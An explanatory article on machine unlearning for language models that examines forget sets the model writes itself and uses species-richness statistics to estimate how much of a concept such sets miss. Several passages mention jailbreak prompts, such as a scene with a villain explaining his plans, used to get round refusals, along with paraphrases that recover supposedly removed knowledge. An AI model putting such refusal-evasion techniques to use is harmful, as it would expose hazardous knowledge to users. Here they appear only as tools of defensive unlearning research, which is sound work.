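# Estimating what self-generated unlearning data leaves out

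## What it means to unlearn a concept from the model's own examples

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has or shows some chosen knowledge or ability, without retraining it from scratch. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have legal reasons to want this, because people can demand the deletion of private data and publishers object when a model reproduces their books. They also have safety reasons, since a model without detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens cannot reveal it, no matter how someone asks. Retraining without the unwanted text would be the cleanest solution, but it costs far too much to repeat for every request.

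Most methods instead train the existing model a little further on examples of what it should forget. Some developers now get those examples by prompting the model itself to write about the unwanted concept. This has advantages, but a model seldom writes about rare things, so they may never enter the data and may survive the training. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they trap, and researchers have begun to use their statistical methods.

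### Forget sets, retain sets and training objectives

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sets up the problem in the standard way. The developer divides the model's training data into a forget set, the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had trained only on the retain set. A language model's full retain set is far too large to use, so developers usually substitute a batch of ordinary text, often from Wikipedia.

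Training then minimises a sum of two terms, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, give as the general form:

total loss = average forget loss over the forget set + average retain loss over the retain set

The retain loss keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text roughly unchanged. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss, and three are common.

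- **Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training backwards, adjusting the model's parameters so that each next word of a forget-set example becomes less likely.
- **Negative preference optimization** does the same, but gives an example less weight as its probability falls below what it was in the original model.
- **Representation misdirection** works on the model's internal activations, pushing those that forget-set text produces towards a meaningless direction while holding those for retain-set text in place.

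Zhang and colleagues proposed the second method because the first, gradient ascent, soon makes the model produce gibberish on every subject. This happens because an example that the model already fails to predict still changes the parameters about as much as before. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the third method in *The WMDP Benchmark*, where they first steered activations towards those of a self-described novice. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), describes a version that steers towards a fixed random vector.

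All three compute the forget term only from forget-set examples, so any loss of knowledge outside the set is a side effect.

The standard set-up assumes that the forget set holds everything the developer wants removed, but real requests are often broader. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) separates forgetting the Harry Potter books, which are a definite list of texts, from forgetting Harry Potter, which is a concept spread through the whole model. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a "real" forget set, the relevant passages in the training corpus, from an "ideal" one, which adds every rewording that carries the same information. Nobody can write out the ideal set for a concept, so any forget set a developer uses is a sample from it.

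### Why developers use the model's own text

The simplest reason to use the model's own examples is that real forget data can be hard to obtain. It is often private, rare or legally regulated, as Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reveal and Release*. A company that wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model also may not want to collect examples of that knowledge first. When Li, Pan and colleagues wrote their test of hazardous knowledge, they removed every question that an expert flagged as sensitive and had lawyers check the rest against US export-control rules.

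If a company asks the person requesting deletion to supply the data, that person has to upload the secrets they want deleted, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Anchors to Supervision*. The company also has trouble checking whether the upload contains someone else's data or a hidden attack on the model. If the model writes the examples instead, the request can be as short as a name.

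A developer with the whole training corpus may still not know which parts of it to use for unlearning. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found stretches of the lyrics to "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. They also found the lyrics elsewhere, in a Python file and a sandwich review. In principle, a developer could find the examples that matter by removing each in turn and retraining the model, but *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) calls this infeasible and uses an approximation.

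The other reason is fit. Outside data may leave out things the model can produce, and it may include things the model never learned. The second error sounds harmless, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, show that it is not. They took a model that had memorised facts about invented authors and ran sixty steps of gradient ascent on some of those facts. The average probability that the model gave to correct answers about other authors, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 0.995 to 0.658. When the forget set also contained facts that the model had never seen, the figure fell to 0.412. (A second measure, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct text, differed much less between the two runs, at 0.640 and 0.609.)

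Jha and colleagues found something similar with songs and books. They built forget sets by keyword search over a large corpus and tested them on six models. On average, the number of passages the models could reproduce fell by 21% for the works targeted for removal and by 23% for other works. Forget sets made from the exact target passages almost eliminated reproduction of those passages but still suppressed many others.

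A self-generated forget set, sampled from the model that will undergo unlearning, should fit that model better than outside data, because the model has at least shown it can produce what is in the set. The results so far are decent. Xie and colleagues found that self-generated data produced forgetting as good as or better than outside data on three tasks, including reducing toxic language. Zhu and colleagues found that one model's own text worked as well as text from a stronger model, while another model did worse with its own text on biosecurity. The fit is still far from perfect, because models also make things up. Kim and colleagues measured how much of each self-generated set concerned facts absent from the model's training, and found 91% for simple free recall and 54% for their own, more careful procedure.

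### The coverage problem

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget chess openings, the named sequences of moves that begin a game. The developer asks the model a thousand times to name an opening and explain it. The Sicilian Defence, the Ruy Lopez and the Queen's Gambit come up repeatedly, but the Sodium Attack (1.Na3) may never appear. If it doesn't, the forget set built from these answers will contain hundreds of passages on the Sicilian and none on the Sodium Attack.

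Each opening is a *variant*, a distinct item of the target concept that counts once however the model words it. The *sampler* is the model together with everything that affects which examples it generates: the prompts, the temperature (a setting for how much chance enters the choice of each word) and the truncation (a rule that discards the least likely words). Changing the prompt or temperature makes a different sampler, with different odds of generating the Sodium Attack.

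Real models can leave out examples they know. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked models to list mathematical theorems, and they warn that rare theorems a model knows might not appear even after hundreds of queries. These omissions seem to matter for unlearning as well. When Li, Zhang and colleagues accepted forget sets that covered less of the target, forgetting became weaker.

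Careful checking against the model's behaviour can lose rare variants. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) aims to make code-writing models forget outdated library functions. For each piece of unfinished code, the team drew five completions and kept the example only if the outdated function appeared in at least one. This excludes functions the model never uses, but a function it writes one time in ten at that point in the code has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of appearing in none of the five. The team started with 145 outdated functions, and the forget sets for its three models ended up with between 76 and 81. Some of the others probably dropped out because there was no suitable code to test them on. The models may never use some of the others, but five completions cannot distinguish those functions from ones the models use rarely.

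### Three questions that sound alike

A developer with a thousand chess samples would like to know how much is missing, which could mean at least three things. An example with invented numbers helps distinguish them. Suppose twenty famous openings make up 95% of the model's answers, in equal shares, and 500 obscure ones split the other 5% equally, so each obscure opening has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on any draw. After a thousand draws, all twenty famous openings will have appeared many times. Each obscure one has about a 9.5% chance of appearing, so the sample will contain roughly 48 of them and lack the other 452.

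The 452 unseen openings have a combined probability of 452 in 10,000, or about 4.5%. This is the *missing mass*, the probability that the sampler's next draw is a variant not yet seen. More than 95% of further draws would repeat something already in the forget set, so a developer watching the output could easily conclude that the job was nearly done.

Here the sampler has never produced 452 (87%) of the 520 variants it could produce. The total of 520, which includes seen and unseen variants, is the *richness*.

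Both answers are correct for the same thousand draws. They differ because the missing mass weights each opening by its probability, while the count treats the Sodium Attack and the Sicilian as one opening each. Neither number can be calculated from the other alone. A missing mass of 4.5% could come from 45 unseen openings with a probability of one in a thousand each, or from 4,500 with a probability of one in a hundred thousand each. But 452 unseen openings with a probability of one in a million each would have a missing mass of less than 0.05%.

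The theorem experiment by Li and colleagues shows the same split in a real model. They asked ChatGPT-4o for twenty theorems 30,000 times, or 600,000 answers in total. After checking names against reference works such as Wikipedia, they had 702 distinct theorems. On average, a new one appeared about once in every 850 requested answers, and the rate will have been lower by the end. Yet they estimated that another 487 would appear if the querying went on for a hundred times as long. By that estimate, about four in ten of the theorems that the longer querying would produce were still missing when almost no new ones were appearing.

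**How much can the unlearned model still do?** This is the question a safety team cares about. *Leftover capability* is what someone can still get from the model about the target concept after unlearning. A developer could answer the first two questions without unlearning anything, because they are about the original model and one sampler. The third is about the unlearned model, which has different parameters and is used by people who choose their own prompts.

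The model may therefore forget some of the 452 openings missing from the forget set. Forgetting can spread to variants that were not in the data, an effect called *spillover*, but the evidence on how far it spreads is mixed. In the WMDP experiments, Li and colleagues trained on research papers and never on the test questions, yet one model's score on biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The training also removed introductory virology that they would have liked to keep. Kim and colleagues saw nearly the opposite with their invented authors. Facts left out of the forget set faded no faster than facts about unrelated authors, even though the forget set held other facts about the same people. Depending on which result chess resembles, the model could forget the Sodium Attack along with the Sicilian or retain almost all its knowledge of it.

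The model may also retain openings that were in the forget set. Training can stop a model from giving an answer in the form used in training without removing the information, so a paraphrased question may still bring it back. Neither the missing mass nor the count of unseen variants would reflect this, because the Sicilian counts as covered in both after appearing once.

How often an opening comes up also depends on what people ask. The Sodium Attack has a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing when someone asks the model for any opening, but a user can bring it up directly by typing 1.Na3 and asking for Black's best reply. Truncation can widen this difference between sampling and use. If it removes an opening from the sampler entirely, that opening is not among the 520, but a user with other settings might still get it.

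A developer also can't infer good coverage from a good test result. Gradient ascent on examples of the Sicilian alone, run for long enough, would leave the model unable to write a sentence, and so unable to explain any opening.

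## How models are made to write their own forget sets, and how much those sets contain

The most direct way to get a forget set from a model is to ask for everything it has learned about a subject. Kim and colleagues used this approach, free recall, as a baseline. They prompted a model to write as many question-and-answer pairs about a person as it could, with no length limit. It wrote about twenty pairs per person, and these contained fewer than one in five of the facts it had learned about those people.

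More elaborate methods try to do better by making the model write about things that do not come up first and by setting a rule for when to stop sampling.

### Outlines and prompt searches

The textbook method of Zhu and colleagues uses an outline to vary the text it generates. Its only input is the name of a domain, such as biosecurity. A model lists ten subdomains, then writes 20 bullet points on each subdomain for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students. It then writes five chapters on each of the 800 bullet points. The team splits these 4,000 chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest.

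An outline probably helps with rare variants. A model that lists "irregular openings" as a branch of chess is more likely to mention the Sodium Attack than one that just names openings a thousand times. But the recipe uses fixed quotas, with no check on whether ten subdomains cover the field or whether another thousand chapters would add anything. Pushing for variety can also produce text that is off the subject. One passage in the biosecurity set is about how people around the world look after their health, with tea-drinking in Asia as the example.

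Reveal-and-Release, a method by Xie and colleagues, uses an algorithm to search for good prompts. It scores each candidate on the relevance and diversity of the resulting text, and combines the two scores in a weighted harmonic mean, so a prompt must do well on both. For toxic language, relevance is a toxicity score. For code, it is the share of programs that pass their tests. A small neural network learns to predict the scores and helps choose which prompts to try next. At the end of each round, the output of the best prompt is added to the forget set, and the next round rewards text that differs from the text already in the set. The search ends after three rounds, regardless of the results.

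The diversity term seems to have had little effect on the prompts. In the toxicity experiment, the three winning prompts were all requests, in nearly the same words, for a response that is "toxic and insulting". Most of the variety in the 89,497 samples therefore probably came from the text openings the team gave the model to continue, which were taken from two public datasets and differed a great deal. The coding experiment also took its problems from a public collection. The model wrote the answers in both experiments, but outside data largely determined what they were about.

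### Working outwards from what the model recalls

The other approach is to use the model's first answers as cues for more. Li and colleagues do this by building what they call a memory graph, and need only a name from the person requesting deletion. They ask the model about the target ten times and extract the names of people, works and places from the answers. Names that recur become nodes in the graph. They then ask about the target again, mentioning one of those names, and add whatever recurs in the new answers. They extend the graph two steps out from the target for real public figures and three for invented authors.

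The method turns the graph into training data by taking random walks through it and having the model write a question and answer for each pair of neighbouring names. The walks favour strong links but become less likely to return to names already visited, which spreads the data out somewhat.

The rule for what counts as recurring tends to exclude rare variants. A name has to appear in at least two of the ten answers for public figures and three of the ten for invented authors. A song that the model mentions in one answer out of ten, on average, has a 26% chance of passing the looser test and a 7% chance of passing the stricter one, though it could still get in later through a different cue. A second filter drops walks whose links have an average weight below 0.3. The weights of the links leaving each name add up to 1, so no name can have more than three links that strong. Li and colleagues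 filter this way deliberately, arguing that strongly memorised content needs the most unlearning and that weak traces are mostly noise. That may be sensible for removing most of what a model says about someone, but it is a poor way to find what the model seldom says.

Li and colleagues also require the forget set to reach a coverage threshold, for example 90%. They note that nobody has a list of what the model memorised about real people. The percentage is therefore presumably a share of what the method has already recovered. If so, facts that never came up do not lower it, and reaching the threshold does not solve the coverage problem.

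CONFS, the method of Kim and colleagues, has four steps:

1. **Confession.** The model receives a name and a request to recall everything about it, including less common details. It does this five times at a moderate temperature.
2. **Splitting into facts.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turns each claim into triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Jaime Vasquez, father's profession, chef). It breaks up any triplet that holds more than one fact.
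3. **Follow-up questions.** If the object of a triplet could have a further attribute, GPT-4o names it. For a book, this might be the year of publication. The original model then supplies the value or answers that it does not know.
4. **Consistency check.** GPT-4o writes questions from the triplets, and the original model answers each one five times. A smaller language model estimates how likely each answer is to contradict the recorded one. The pair stays in the forget set if the average is below 0.7.

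Variety comes from the repeated confessions and the follow-ups, and sampling stops when the fixed budget runs out. The process takes about four minutes per person. The follow-ups can only add detail to what the model has already mentioned, so if none of the five confessions includes a particular book, no follow-up will be about its publication year.

### Stopping when new text looks like the old

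Of these methods, only BiForget, from Xu and colleagues, has a stopping rule that responds to the samples themselves. The model first lists "seeds", such as characters or concepts from the domain, and then answers standard prompts about each seed at four temperatures between 0.6 and 1.2. A program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. After each batch, the method calculates the average distance between all pairs of answers so far:

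average distance = mean of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of embeddings

If this average has changed by less than 0.001 since the last check, sampling from the seeds stops.

A second stage looks for material that ordinary prompts miss. It collects 1,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to get round a model's refusals, for example by setting a scene in which a villain explains his plans. It also generates question-and-answer pairs, with a budget of 1,000, and keeps those in which even the least predictable fifth of the words had fairly high probability, which suggests memorised text. These probes seem to help. With gradient ascent on the Harry Potter books, a measure of how much the unlearned model still reveals about its training data was −15.1 with both probes and −24.5 with neither, where zero matches a model trained without the books.

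The stopping rule is less informative than it looks. Suppose the forget set already has *n* texts and a new one arrives. A little algebra gives the effect on the average:

change = 2 × (new text's average distance from the others − current average) / (*n* + 1)

With 1,000 texts in the set, adding one that lies 0.3 further from the others than usual changes the average by only 0.0006. That is below the threshold, even if the text introduces a variant the model has never mentioned before. A batch full of unusual material would still change the average by more than the threshold, but one or two rare items among many familiar ones would not.

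The chess example, with its twenty famous openings and 500 obscure ones that share 5% of the answers, shows how much such a rule could miss. Let the distance between two answers be 0 if they name the same opening and 1 if they don't. The average distance between two random answers is then about 0.955, and it would be about the same if 5,000 obscure openings shared that 5%, because nearly all the repeats come from the famous twenty. After a thousand draws the average would have settled near that value, and another hundred draws would usually change it by much less than 0.001. The rule would therefore stop the sampling with 452 of the 500 obscure openings still unseen, or about 4,950 of the 5,000.

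The average converges because a few hundred samples are enough to measure it. Xu and colleagues describe the converged set as a comprehensive proxy for the full scope of what the model should forget, but the test shows only that more text from the same sampler will have about the same spread of meanings.

### What diversity scores measure

The same problem affects the scores that researchers use to compare forget sets. Xie and colleagues use the Vendi score. To calculate it, they put the similarity between every pair of texts into a matrix. Dividing the matrix by the number of texts gives it eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on that add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

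Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

A hundred identical texts score 1, and a hundred texts with nothing in common score 100. The score is therefore a kind of effective number of different items in the sample, and it depends mostly on the common ones. In the chess example, with similarity 1 for the same opening and 0 otherwise, a thousand draws would score about 25, although they include about 68 different openings. The score would still be about 25 if there were 5,000 obscure openings to find, so a developer could not tell from it whether hundreds or thousands were missing.

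Zhu and colleagues use Self-BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words each text shares with the rest of the set. A lower score means more varied wording. Self-BLEU is an even poorer measure of how many variants the set contains, because a second passage on the Sicilian Defence, worded differently, can lower the score as much as a first passage on the Sodium Attack.

Both scores describe only how the sampled texts differ from each other, and neither was designed to estimate what the sample leaves out. Estimating what is missing also requires using the pattern of repeats in the sample to infer something about the sampler that produced it.

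Results are mixed on whether more diverse forget sets work better. Zhu and colleagues removed the stages of their outline one at a time. On biosecurity, Self-BLEU rose from 0.758 with the full outline to 0.930 when the model wrote chapters from the domain name alone. They also scored each unlearned model by averaging its percentage loss on the target subject with its percentage change on general tests. This score fell from 17.8 to 14.2 on biosecurity and from 28.1 to 21.7 on Harry Potter, so the more varied sets did better on those subjects. On cybersecurity, the score barely changed (17.3 to 16.9).

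The results behind the biosecurity average also differed between unlearning methods. With representation misdirection, the least varied set gave the best results on both models that the team tested. The full outline did better overall because of the other two methods. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' data, the expert-curated biosecurity set was the least varied of five by their embedding-based diversity measure. Yet with representation misdirection it reduced a model's score on hazardous biology questions from 71% to 28%, while a much more varied set of filtered papers reduced it only to 56%.

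### Counting what a forget set contains

Measuring coverage directly requires knowing what the model has learned. Kim and colleagues knew this because they used TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on twenty question-and-answer pairs about each author, and because the authors are fictional, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else. For twenty of these authors, the team compared each self-generated set with the complete list of 400 pairs.

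For each known pair, a program found the three most similar items about the same author in the self-generated set. GPT-4o then judged whether any of them stated the same fact. It accepted paraphrases, but both the attribute and its value had to match. In the table, recall is the share of the 400 known pairs that have a match, and precision is the share of self-generated items that match a known pair.

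| Forget set | Items | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 400 pairs, judged against themselves | 400 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Free recall | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| CONFS without follow-ups or consistency check | 634 | 34.5% | 17.8% |
| CONFS with follow-ups, before the check | 757 | 37.5% | 22.7% |
| Full CONFS | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

The first row shows that the judging procedure itself loses less than 2%. The RWKU-style set follows the prompts of RWKU, an unlearning benchmark about real public figures. It has ten times as many items as the original data but the lowest recall of all, so a set's size is not evidence of its coverage. Its recall may be low because most of the sample questions are about an author's writing style, influences or settings, which a model can discuss at length without stating any fact from the list.

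Follow-up questions raised recall by only three percentage points. The consistency check removed more than half of the items without reducing recall, so most of the removed items matched nothing on the list. Recall rose slightly, from 37.5% to 37.8%, which can happen because deleting items can change which three candidates the judge sees. The choice of GPT-4o to sort the facts mattered little, since recall was 37.4% and 35.0% with two smaller open models.

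Even the best method thus missed 62% of the list under this test. Before unlearning, the model gave the correct answers to these 400 questions an average probability of 0.99, so it had learned practically everything on the list. But it produced only a minority of that information when given a name and asked for everything.

The 37.8% is probably too low, though, because a single item has to cover the whole of a known answer to count as a match, and CONFS deliberately splits answers into small facts. For example, one known answer gives an author's full name and his birthplace, Dhaka, Bangladesh. The CONFS set has one item linking him to Dhaka and another linking him to Bangladesh, but the judge gave no credit for either. Kim and colleagues inspected the misses by hand and found that in more than half of them, at least one component of the answer was in the forget set.

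About 249 of the 400 pairs were misses, which puts coverage at about 38%. If every partial match counted in full, at least 125 of those misses would become hits, and coverage would rise to about 69% or more. Counting them all is too generous, though. Another author was born in Tehran, for example, and the nearest item in the set is only that he lives there. A fair figure for CONFS is somewhere between 38% and roughly 70%, and I would not trust a more precise one.

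A smaller check by Li and colleagues shows that methods differ in what they miss. They checked forget sets against eight entries in TOFU author profiles. The memory graph recovered six, including birth year and awards, but missed gender and the parents' occupations. A simpler method, in which the model writes its own questions and answers, recovered three, including the parents' occupations. For real public figures, the team found little overlap between the fifty most frequent names in sets from different methods. Because the methods sample differently, a gap in one set may be easy to fill from another.

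### Results against outside data

Incomplete forget sets can still produce respectable unlearning results. Xie and colleagues compared self-generated and outside data after adjusting the strength of unlearning so that both reduced toxicity by about the same amount. They measured the damage to ordinary language by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Outside data raised perplexity from 7.2 to 10.4, while the model's own continuations of the same text openings raised it only to 7.8. In a second task, the model had to stop picking out people's names in a passage but still pick out places, dates and other items. Its average score on the retained items was 0.28 with its own data and 0.23 with outside data.

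Zhu and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether a model should write its own forget set. They had GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B each write a biosecurity textbook using the same recipe, then used each textbook to unlearn biosecurity in Mistral and Llama. The table gives the two models' scores on hazardous biology questions after unlearning. Guessing would score 25%.

| Author of the forget set | Mistral (67.5% before) | Llama 3 (71.0% before) |
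|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.8% | 37.7% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3 | 49.4% | 53.1% |

On biosecurity, Mistral did best with its own text, which is consistent with the argument from fit. Llama 3's text worked worst for both Llama 3 and Mistral, so the problem seems to be what Llama 3 wrote rather than a mismatch between the model that wrote the text and the model that used it. On Harry Potter, the textbooks from all three models worked about equally well.

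A different way of generating the set may solve this. Xu and colleagues also had Llama 3 write its own biosecurity forget set, using BiForget's seeds and jailbreak prompts. Under representation misdirection, the score fell to 26.5% with this set, compared with 28.4% with the expert-curated set. On cybersecurity, the self-generated set did worse than the curated one with all three unlearning methods, and with one of them the scores were 33.9% and 27.1%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity, which limits what it can write.

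Small gaps in such comparisons deserve little weight. Both teams tested the GPT-4o-mini biosecurity textbook on Llama 3 with representation misdirection, but Zhu and colleagues report a score of 49.2% afterwards and Xu and colleagues report 33.0%. Because the data, model and method were the same, the 16-point difference must come from tuning and other experimental details.

On TOFU, where the original training data are the natural standard, a model unlearning from self-generated sets usually forgets less of what it should forget and keeps more of what it should keep. Under gradient ascent, Li and colleagues found that the average probability of the correct answers fell from 0.995 to 0.035 with the original data and to 0.149 with the memory graph's data. The model's overall score on what it should keep was 0.33 with the original data and 0.52 with the memory graph's.

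Kim and colleagues' results also show why a developer can't infer a forget set's coverage from a forgetting score. Under gradient ascent, the RWKU-style set reduced the probability of correct answers about the target authors to 0.385, almost as low as the 0.372 for CONFS, which had more than twice the recall. Much of the RWKU-style set's apparent success was general damage to the model, because it also reduced the probability of correct answers about authors the model should have remembered to 0.368, compared with 0.621 for CONFS.

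### Doing without a list

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, avoid the need to list what the model should forget. The developer specifies only what to keep, such as medicine, and training tries to remove everything else. The model writes text on whatever subjects it likes, and the forget loss is the average log-probability of that text. Lowering this pushes the model towards giving every possible next word the same probability. In symbols, for texts of *T* words from a vocabulary of size *V*:

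forget loss = KL(model ‖ uniform) − *T* log *V*

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's predictions are from uniform, and the second term is a constant. Meanwhile, ordinary training on medical questions and answers preserves the permitted domain. Sampling stops after a fixed 10,000 steps of four texts each.

The team compared this with unlearning from a list of 40,000 harmful examples. On a small Llama model, both methods reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests to zero. With jailbreak prompts that were not used in training for either method, harmful requests still succeeded 21–23% of the time after list-based unlearning, and at most 0.3% after exclusive unlearning. Average accuracy on medical multiple-choice tests was 36.1%, slightly below the original model's 36.7%. Part of the protection comes from an extra step used with both methods, which replaces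 the gibberish with a fixed refusal when the model's predictions are close to uniform.

The model loses everything outside the permitted domain, and Sasaki and colleagues accept that the method suits general-purpose models less well. The method also does not remove dangerous knowledge inside the domain, so a model that has to stay good at medicine will presumably keep a fair amount of knowledge about pathogens.

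Rare variants remain a smaller concern. The forget loss still comes from text the model writes, so an obscure subject contributes almost nothing to it directly. The method depends on the push towards uniform predictions spreading to subjects missing from that text. The jailbreak results suggest that it spreads widely, but they measure whether the model complies with harmful requests, not whether it retains a particular rare fact.

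## Deciding what counts as one variant

Every method for estimating what a sample leaves out starts from a table of how often each variant appeared in it. The most informative entries are the number of *singletons* (f1), variants that appeared exactly once, and the number of *doubletons* (f2), variants that appeared exactly twice. When many variants appeared only once or twice, many others are probably missing from the sample.

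A model produces text, so the developer has to build this table, and small decisions along the way can change f1 a great deal.

### From text to counts

KnowSum, the procedure that Li and colleagues used for their theorem experiment, builds the table in four steps:

1. **Split** each response into items. This is easy for theorems, because the prompt asks for twenty names separated by commas.
2. **Discard** invalid items. A program looks for each name in Wikipedia, then in MathSciNet (a database of mathematical publications), then in ProofWiki, and drops any name it cannot find.
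3. **Merge** different names for the same thing. "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem" count as one variant.
4. **Count** how often each variant appeared, then how many variants appeared once, twice and so on.

A chess example shows how much depends on merging. Suppose a model is asked to name an opening twenty times. It answers the Sicilian Defence six times, the Queen's Gambit four times, the Ruy Lopez three times, and the Spanish Opening, Polish Opening, Sokolsky Opening, Najdorf Variation, Dragon Variation, Sodium Attack and Grob Attack once each.

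Some of these names overlap. "Spanish Opening" is another name for the Ruy Lopez, and "Sokolsky Opening" for the Polish. The Najdorf and the Dragon are branches of the Sicilian. The Polish, the Sodium Attack and the Grob are different openings, but all three begin with an unusual move by White.

| Merging rule | Variants | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every name as separate | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Merge names for the same opening | 8 | 4 | 1 |
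| Also merge branches into their parent opening | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Also merge all unusual first moves | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The usual estimate of the missing mass is f1, the number of variants seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. Depending on what counts as one variant, the same twenty answers could give an estimated 35%, 20%, 10% or 0% chance that the next opening is new.

The first rule is wrong because it counts some openings twice. The choice among the others depends on the purpose of the table. For unlearning, it makes sense to merge two items if training on one would make the model forget the other. If passages about the Sicilian in general would also remove the Najdorf, a separate row for the Najdorf exaggerates the gap. Developers seldom know in advance whether forgetting will spread this way. Kim and colleagues found that forgetting some facts about an invented author had no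 special effect on other facts about the same person. Until someone has tested the items in question, merging only true synonyms is safer.

### Catalogues

Where a good catalogue exists, it can settle both which names are valid and which refer to the same thing. For diseases, Li and colleagues used the Disease Ontology, a reference list that gives each of 11,872 diseases an identifier and records its synonyms. Names with the same identifier count as one variant.

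The lookup only tests whether a matching page exists, so "List of Theorems" passes. It was the third most common "theorem" from Mistral 7B, with 574 appearances. The estimate also depends on which items count as valid. When the team accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and similar results as well as theorems, its estimated total for ChatGPT-4o doubled.

Merging can wrongly combine different theorems or leave two names for one theorem separate. A theorem's identifier normally comes from the title of the page that confirms it, but for MathSciNet it comes from the search query, so the second error may occur there. It would mostly affect obscure theorems, because the program only searches MathSciNet when Wikipedia has no match.

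For diseases, the program matches a name to the first listed one whose spelling is at least 90% similar. This may explain why a small Qwen model apparently named "maturity-onset diabetes of the young type 1", a rare inherited condition, 3,295 times in 3,000 responses, more often than asthma. The names of the condition's types differ only in the final number, so the program could easily have recorded several of them as type 1. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's training data explain such differences, but it seems at least as likely that the program counted different diseases as one.

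A catalogue's level of detail may also be wrong for the purpose. The *Encyclopaedia of Chess Openings* divides the Sicilian among eighty codes, but puts the Sodium Attack, the Grob and the Polish under one code, A00. Its editors sensibly gave more space to openings that people often play, but a developer looking for rare variants needs more detail on the openings that people seldom play.

### Facts as units

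Nobody has a catalogue of the information a model stores about a private person, but the fact triplets that Kim and colleagues extract in CONFS can serve as units instead. For example, one claim about Donald Trump's education contains a university, a business school and a degree, and each can become its own triplet.

Triplets keep a long answer from counting as a single variant, but those that state the same fact still need merging. When the team replaced GPT-4o with a Llama model for this step, a question about an author's "birth city" became one about the city where she "is located". A program that compares relation names would count these as two facts. The question-and-answer pairs that CONFS produces for training are also a poor unit to count, because the method writes two questions for each fact that came from a follow-up, and one of them asks again for something the model had already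 mentioned.

Without a catalogue, CONFS can test validity only with its consistency check, so a false answer passes if the model gives it consistently. Kim and colleagues defend this by arguing that users will get the same false answer, which seems right for unlearning. The check is also less biased against rare variants than a rule that an item must recur in several free responses, because the model is asked about each fact directly. A model might seldom mention someone's birthplace but give it reliably when asked.

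When the team loosened the cut-off for contradiction from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, the forget set grew from 253 items to 300 and then 390. The share of known facts it matched barely changed, so counting items would have overstated the gain in coverage.

### Clusters of similar text

For open-ended answers, the remaining option is to group texts by similarity. Li and colleagues did this when they asked models to think up uses for language models. They embedded each answer and treated two answers as the same idea if the distance between their embeddings was below a threshold.

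The threshold came from the typical distances between neighbouring answers, pooled across all nine models in the study, so adding a tenth model could change which of the first model's ideas count as the same. The team tried four thresholds, and for six of the models the share of ideas already seen stayed between 20% and 25%. This is some reassurance about the share but not about the totals, because a coarser threshold can reduce both the number seen and the estimated total while leaving the share about the same.

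The clearest evidence on this problem comes from Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They build good prompts out of short instructions, such as "no filler words", and wanted to know how many useful instructions their search had not yet found. For each of five benchmarks, they had a model propose 60 instructions in each of three separate runs. They then merged instructions by word overlap:

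overlap = words that both instructions contain / words that either contains

With a threshold of 0.5, nearly every instruction was its own variant, and the estimated chance that the next one would be new stayed close to 100%, as if the supply were endless. With a threshold of 0.25, the same data gave finite totals, from about 191 instructions for a fact-checking benchmark to about 550 for an instruction-following benchmark. Spangher and colleagues conclude from this that whether a set of variants appears to run out depends on how finely it is divided.

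Neither threshold is clearly right. "Keep the answer short" and "keep your answer brief" have an overlap of 0.33, so the finer rule separates them even though they mean the same thing. "Always mention the source" and "never mention the source" have an overlap of 0.6, so both rules merge two opposite instructions. Embeddings would handle the first pair better, but they can also place opposites close together. Developers who use clusters should choose their thresholds before seeing the estimates and report results for at least two.

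### False singletons and hidden variants

Invented items and missed duplicates in the table usually appear only once, so they add false singletons and make the estimates too high.

In the earlier example, 500 obscure openings shared 5% of the answers and twenty famous ones shared the rest. A thousand draws would contain about 45 singletons, which correctly puts the missing mass at 4.5%. Now suppose the model invents an opening in 2% of its answers and never invents the same one twice. The estimate rises to about 6.4%. With more sampling, real singletons become rarer as openings repeat, but inventions keep arriving at the same rate, so the estimate can never fall much below 2%. In the theorem experiment, which requested 600,000 answers, an invention rate of 1% would have added about 6,000 false theorems to the 702 real ones if nobody had checked.

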